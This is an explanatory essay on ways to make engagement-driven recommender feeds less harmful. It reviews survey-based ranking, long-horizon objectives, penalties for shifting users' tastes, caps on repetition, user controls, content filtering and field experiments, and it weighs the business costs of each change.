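Laws such as the EU's Digital Services Act require companies to reduce risk but largely leave engineers to work out how. Engineers can change what a recommender measures, how far ahead it optimizes, how many similar items it shows, what users can tell it, and which items it may suggest. In field tests, such changes have often improved what people see, and some have increased use. They have rarely changed general wellbeing measurably, and one made it worse.

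### Adding survey answers and quality scores

The simplest remedy is to add terms to the scoring formula. A service asks a small random sample of users about an item they have just seen, trains a model to predict everyone else's answers, and adds the prediction to each item's score. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes such a system, which asks people to rate from 1 to 5 how well a video matches their interests. The system gives a modest boost to videos with high predicted ratings and moves those with low ones down.

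In an A/B test with more than 10 million users, high ratings in the survey rose by 5.4% and low ratings fell by 6.84%. Total engagement rose by 5.2%, and violations of Facebook's content rules fell by 0.34%. The better ratings are unsurprising, since Meta had trained the model to predict them. The test also does not show whether anyone was better off. Someone with an eating disorder could truthfully answer that dieting videos match their interests, and someone who already loses sleep because of the feed may lose more if its recommendations improve.

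Sources differ on how common such surveys are. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop with staff from seven large platforms, five of which used such surveys. The Knight-Georgetown Institute, looking at recommenders more widely, calls their use "far from pervasive".

Predicting the answers is hard. One platform at the workshop reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers. If the relationship is linear, posts with predicted answers two standard deviations above the mean will, on average, get actual answers only 0.4 standard deviations above the mean. The prediction can still help as one term among many, but it would be a poor objective by itself. The wording of the question also matters, since "Was this worth your time?" is so easy to satisfy that it barely separates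 good posts from very good ones.

Quality scores belong to the item and are the same for every viewer. Paid raters might label a sample of posts as clickbait or spam, and a model then labels the rest. The company doesn't have to ask users anything, but it does have to decide what counts as quality.

### Aiming for the long term

A company can also choose items for their effect over days or months. In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) asked users of a large social media platform how likely they were to come back for more posts like the one they had just seen. Adding the answers to a model that predicts whether people return the next day raised its accuracy from 78% to 83%. Answers about whether a video was worth users' time or matched their interests produced no significant improvement.

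The researchers, who work at Meta, then put a prediction of the answer into the ranking:

final score = base score + α (if p > 0.76) − β × (0.38 − p) (if p < 0.38)

Here p is the predicted probability that the person would say they were likely to return, and α and β set the size of the boost and the penalty. Over 14 days, visits per user rose by about 0.03%, reported content fell by 1.4%, and "not interested" responses fell by 2.6%.

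These are real improvements, but the question is about returning, which is what the company wants. A person who checks the app compulsively could honestly answer "very likely". The "worth your time" answers did not help predict who came back, which is a reason to doubt that return and benefit are the same thing. Bakhshi and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't establish longer-run value to users. Optimizing over a long horizon also increases the incentive to change people's tastes, as in the example of the reader made easier to please by a month of partisan articles.

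Facebook's experience shows that a new objective can bring new side effects. In 2018 it began to favour "meaningful social interaction" by giving extra weight to comments and shares. The proportion of people reporting the highest satisfaction rose by 0.5%, but a survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general wellbeing, according to Cunningham and colleagues. Arguments also attract comments and shares. In 2021 Facebook stopped using predicted comments or shares to rank political posts higher, after internal analyses found that highly engaging political and health posts tended to be of low quality.

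Any measurable replacement for engagement is also a proxy. A system optimized for it will favor items that the measure overrates, and creators will learn to make such items. Using several imperfect measures helps if their errors differ, because an item then has to score well on all of them.

### Penalising changes in taste

None of these measures puts a value on how a recommender changes people. If a system completely replaced someone's tastes and then satisfied the new ones, its score would be excellent. In their 2022 paper, Carroll and colleagues propose a method for estimating and limiting such changes before a company releases a recommender:

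1. Collect records of what people saw and what they chose, and train a model to infer their tastes and predict how those tastes will develop.
2. Use the model to simulate how the same people's tastes would change under the new recommender.
3. Define some "safe shifts", meaning changes in taste that seem unlikely to be a problem, and measure how far the simulated changes depart from them.
4. Train the recommender on the simulated people, with a penalty for departing from the safe shifts.

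The method calculates an item's value to a person by multiplying two lists of numbers, as in collaborative filtering. Let xₜ be the item that the person picks at step t, uₜ their tastes at that point, and sₜ the tastes they would have had after a safe shift. The distance from safety is:

D = Σₜ E[(xₜ · uₜ) − (xₜ · sₜ)]

E is the expected value. D is large when people enjoy what they pick but would not have enjoyed it if their tastes had developed safely.

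The researchers use two versions of sₜ. One is u₀, the person's tastes at the start. The other is nₜ, the tastes they would have developed if the recommendations had been random. The recommender then maximises:

Σₜ E[(xₜ · uₜ) + ν₁(xₜ · u₀) + ν₂(xₜ · nₜ)]

The weights ν₁ and ν₂ set how much the safe tastes count. Adding these terms is equivalent to subtracting a penalty for distance from the safe tastes. Here r is an item's value under the person's current tastes, which measures engagement, r₀ is its value under their initial tastes, and rₙ is its value under the random-feed tastes. Subtracting a third of each difference from r gives r − ⅓(r − r₀) − ⅓(r − rₙ) = ⅓(r + r₀ + rₙ), which weights all three equally, as the researchers did.

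Suppose a feed of partisan articles has made a reader partisan. The reader now values such an article at 0.9, but would have valued it at 0.2 with their initial tastes and at 0.3 after a random feed. These three values add up to 1.4. A neutral feed would have left the reader's tastes unchanged, and its articles would be worth 0.6 by all three standards, for a total of 1.8. A system that counts only current enjoyment would select the partisan feed, while the penalised system, which uses the total, would select the neutral one.

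The researchers tested the method on simulated users whose choices became more predictable when they had certain tastes. This created an incentive for the recommender to shift users toward those tastes. The table shows the total value of users' choices, averaged over 1,000 simulated histories.

| Tastes used to value the choices | Short-sighted, no penalty | Long-horizon, no penalty | Long-horizon, with penalty |
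|---|---|---|---|
| Current tastes (engagement) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial tastes | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Tastes after a random feed | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, the long-horizon system got the most engagement by leading users to items they would have found worthless at the start. With the penalty, its engagement was 30% lower, but only about 8% lower than that of the short-sighted system, which is closer to what many services use.

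Those results assume that the company knows exactly how tastes change. When the researchers used a model that had learned this from past behaviour, the penalised system still did far better, with a sum of 15.52 against 3.36. But the learned model scored the unpenalised system at 7.17, more than twice its true score. A company relying on such a model could pick the safer of two systems and still underestimate how much the other would change people.

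The method also needs an assumption about how people's tastes lead to their choices, and real tastes are probably more complicated than simulated ones.

### Which changes of taste are legitimate?

The hardest part of the method is choosing which shifts count as safe. If the baseline is a person's initial tastes, the method treats every change as suspect, including learning to enjoy jazz or losing interest in gambling. It also assumes that the initial tastes were good. If the records of Nora, the teenager who lingered on sad videos, begin in her bad week at school, the penalty would favour keeping her tastes as they were that week. Carroll and colleagues call this baseline very crude and say nobody should want a system that actively holds people's tastes still.

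A random feed allows for change in tastes, but it isn't neutral because it reflects whatever the catalogue contains. On a service where most videos are about dieting, tastes would "naturally" drift towards dieting. The researchers' ideal is how tastes would develop in someone who could see and consider everything available. Nobody can collect data on such a person, so the researchers use random recommendations as a rough substitute.

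Asking people whether they approve of a change doesn't fully solve the problem either. A reader who has become more partisan may be glad of it because they are now more partisan. Asking in advance avoids this, but people can't easily judge a taste they haven't yet acquired.

Whether a change in taste is legitimate seems to depend at least partly on how it came about. Someone who chose a music course and came to love opera has less to complain about than someone whose feed steered them to opera because opera fans are easier to predict, even if both end up with the same taste. The distance between two sets of tastes doesn't show how the change happened. The method is therefore more convincing as a way for staff to spot recommenders that need a closer look than as a definition of what is good for people.

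### Limits on repetition

A service can limit repetition without working out what each user likes. It can group videos by subject and cap each subject's share of the feed, or space similar videos out. In the earlier example, sad videos eventually made up 31 of every 100 in Nora's feed. A cap of 10 in every 100 would keep them at that level from the third round onwards.

The cap would also cut Nora's viewing time from 27 minutes per hundred videos to 20. Few users are like Nora, so average viewing time might fall only slightly, but the cap would still look like a loss in an A/B test based only on viewing time.

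Reducing this harm does not always reduce engagement. When Facebook showed fewer borderline videos to people who had been getting a lot of them, their interactions rose slightly. Cunningham and colleagues cite research at YouTube on reducing "unhealthy" viewing among the 5% of users most exposed to it. Targeting the most exposed users makes sense for harm that accumulates.

A cap works only as well as its categories. If they put recovery videos and videos that promote self-harm under the same subject, the cap limits both. TikTok says it already breaks up repetitive sequences, but neither Amnesty International nor the European Commission found its efforts effective.

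### Controls and resets

Services can also let users correct the feed themselves. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, tested this on TikTok's phone app with artificial accounts, each set up to watch videos about cooking, fitness or sports betting. After an account had watched videos on its topic, they copied its viewing history onto new accounts, so that accounts with the same history could behave differently. Some of the new accounts then skipped every video on the topic, while others watched these videos but marked each one "Not Interested".

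Both actions reduced the number of videos on the topic, and the button usually worked better, even though those accounts had watched the videos first. TikTok's system can therefore give an explicit request more weight than viewing time. But users only see the button if they open the "Share" menu or hold a finger on the video.

The improvement often didn't last. When accounts stopped signalling disinterest and went back to watching such videos, many of their feeds filled up with the topic again, especially cooking and fitness. That would suit someone who had changed their mind, but for someone trying to avoid dieting videos, a few weak moments could undo the earlier effort. A service could keep applying "Not Interested" until the user withdraws it, which would protect people still avoiding a topic and only slightly inconvenience those who had changed their minds.

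At most platforms in the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe, only a few percent of people used these controls, although one platform had raised participation as much as tenfold with measures such as prompts and more visible buttons. Defaults matter more than optional controls. When Meta let people hide the number of likes on posts, 0.72% chose to do so, but 35% left them hidden when that was the default.

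Even rarely used controls can help people who don't use them, because a model can learn from the feedback. Facebook found in 2022 that adding predicted dislikes to its ranking improved answers to the "worth your time" question by 3.3% and reduced inflammatory viral posts by 8–10%.

Language models may allow feed controls to capture more of what people want, but people would still have to use the controls. *The Ranking Effect* (2025) mentions a tool by Kolluri and others that lets people reorder their feeds by 78 values, such as wisdom and usefulness.

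### Removing risky items

If a company knows that an item is dangerous, it can stop suggesting the item and still let people search for it. Amazon could have done this with the products it allegedly suggested beside a toxic chemical. This has little downside, but someone must first identify the item as dangerous.

The content labels that a filter needs are often missing. In *Datasets for Navigating Sensitive Topics in Recommendation Systems*, Kovacs, Kazemian and colleagues (2025) matched 32,604 films with 137 content warnings that visitors to a website had voted on. About 79% of the possible film-warning pairs had no votes. A filter that removes only films with a confirmed warning will miss many that should have one, while a filter that allows only films confirmed as safe will remove most of the catalogue. Kovacs and colleagues would rather let people avoid particular subjects than ban those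 subjects for everyone, since a film that distresses one viewer may be another's favourite.

Removing toxic content can also cause harm. In *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (2026), Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues used a browser extension to hide rude or abusive posts and comments on Facebook, X and Reddit for six weeks. They expected that this might help or hurt. Symptoms of anxiety and depression rose by 0.15 standard deviations, and the share of people with at least moderate symptoms rose by 12 percentage points. Hiding a similar amount of material at random had no such effect, so the disruption alone doesn't explain the result.

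Loneliness may explain part of it. People whose feeds had toxic posts hidden reported feeling lonelier, and symptoms worsened more among those whose feeds contained more posts from friends and other ordinary users. An angry post from a cousin may be unpleasant to read, but it also helps the reader keep up with the cousin's life. The researchers suggest labelling such posts instead of hiding them, or treating posts from friends more leniently.

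The main analysis covers only 664 of the 1,394 people who enrolled, though dropping out was unrelated to which version they received. The effect is also surprisingly large, since Cunningham and colleagues report that ranking changes typically move broad outcomes such as wellbeing by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. Other teams should repeat the experiment before companies redesign their filters around it, but the result is good evidence that a well-meant filter needs testing on people as well as on posts.

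### Redesigned feeds in the field

In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, Stray and colleagues found a small average fall in polarisation and no change in wellbeing, but their five designs varied:

| Change to the feed | Effect on polarisation (standard deviations) | Effect on reported experiences |
|---|---|---|
| Raise constructive posts and lower toxic ones | −0.042 | No significant change |
| Add news from varied, credible sources | −0.044 | Worse (−0.068) |
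| Replace political posts with ones that challenge stereotypes | Not significant | Worse (−0.064) |

The other two designs, which promoted constructive posts alone or favoured posts likely to appeal to both parties, had no significant effect on polarisation. Adding news worked about as well as demoting toxic posts but made the services less pleasant to use, perhaps because the news replaced posts from accounts people had chosen. On these measures, promoting constructive posts while demoting toxic ones looks best. But the differences between designs are uncertain, and part of the reduction in polarisation came from people feeling less warm towards their own side.

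Time spent on the services fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.20 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X. Piccardi and colleagues, who moved hostile posts up or down on X, likewise found no significant effect on how often people reposted or favourited. Changing which political posts people see does not seem to reduce engagement much. Such tests are expensive for outsiders, though. In their call for entries, Stray and colleagues estimated that recruiting and paying participants would cost about $50,000 per design.

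### What a company gives up

Dropping engagement from the ranking altogether reduces use much more. When Facebook and Instagram gave people roughly chronological feeds in 2020, time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months. Users whom Twitter kept on a chronological feed for years saw about 38% fewer posts a day, according to Cunningham and colleagues. If rivals keep their engagement-based feeds, a company that drops its own will probably lose advertising revenue and some of its users to them.

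Smaller changes can eventually increase use of a platform, though often only after months or years. When YouTube demoted "trashy" or tabloid-style videos, watch time was 0.5% lower after three weeks but higher than in the comparison group after three months. Facebook did the reverse for a random group of users by removing some of its quality scores. After a month, these users were seeing about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than other users.

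Companies typically test a feature for one or two weeks before deciding whether to launch it. After a test that short, a company looking only at viewing would probably have rejected YouTube's improvement and approved the change that made Facebook worse. Some of the apparent conflict between profit and quality therefore comes from measuring too soon. In Lawfare, people with long experience of large platforms similarly argue that companies that want to last have to look beyond engagement.

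The published successes probably make such changes look less harmful to a company's business than they are, because a company has little reason to launch a change that permanently lowers retention, or to write about one. A struggling service may also be unable to wait three months for its users to come back while a rival gains from the initial loss. Rules that apply to every competitor would reduce that disadvantage.

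How much a company must give up also depends on the harm. It can reduce the clickbait or hostility in a feed and still keep people watching, or even increase retention. But if the harm is that people watch until three in the morning, improving the feed's quality isn't enough, and the company has to accept less use, at least at night.
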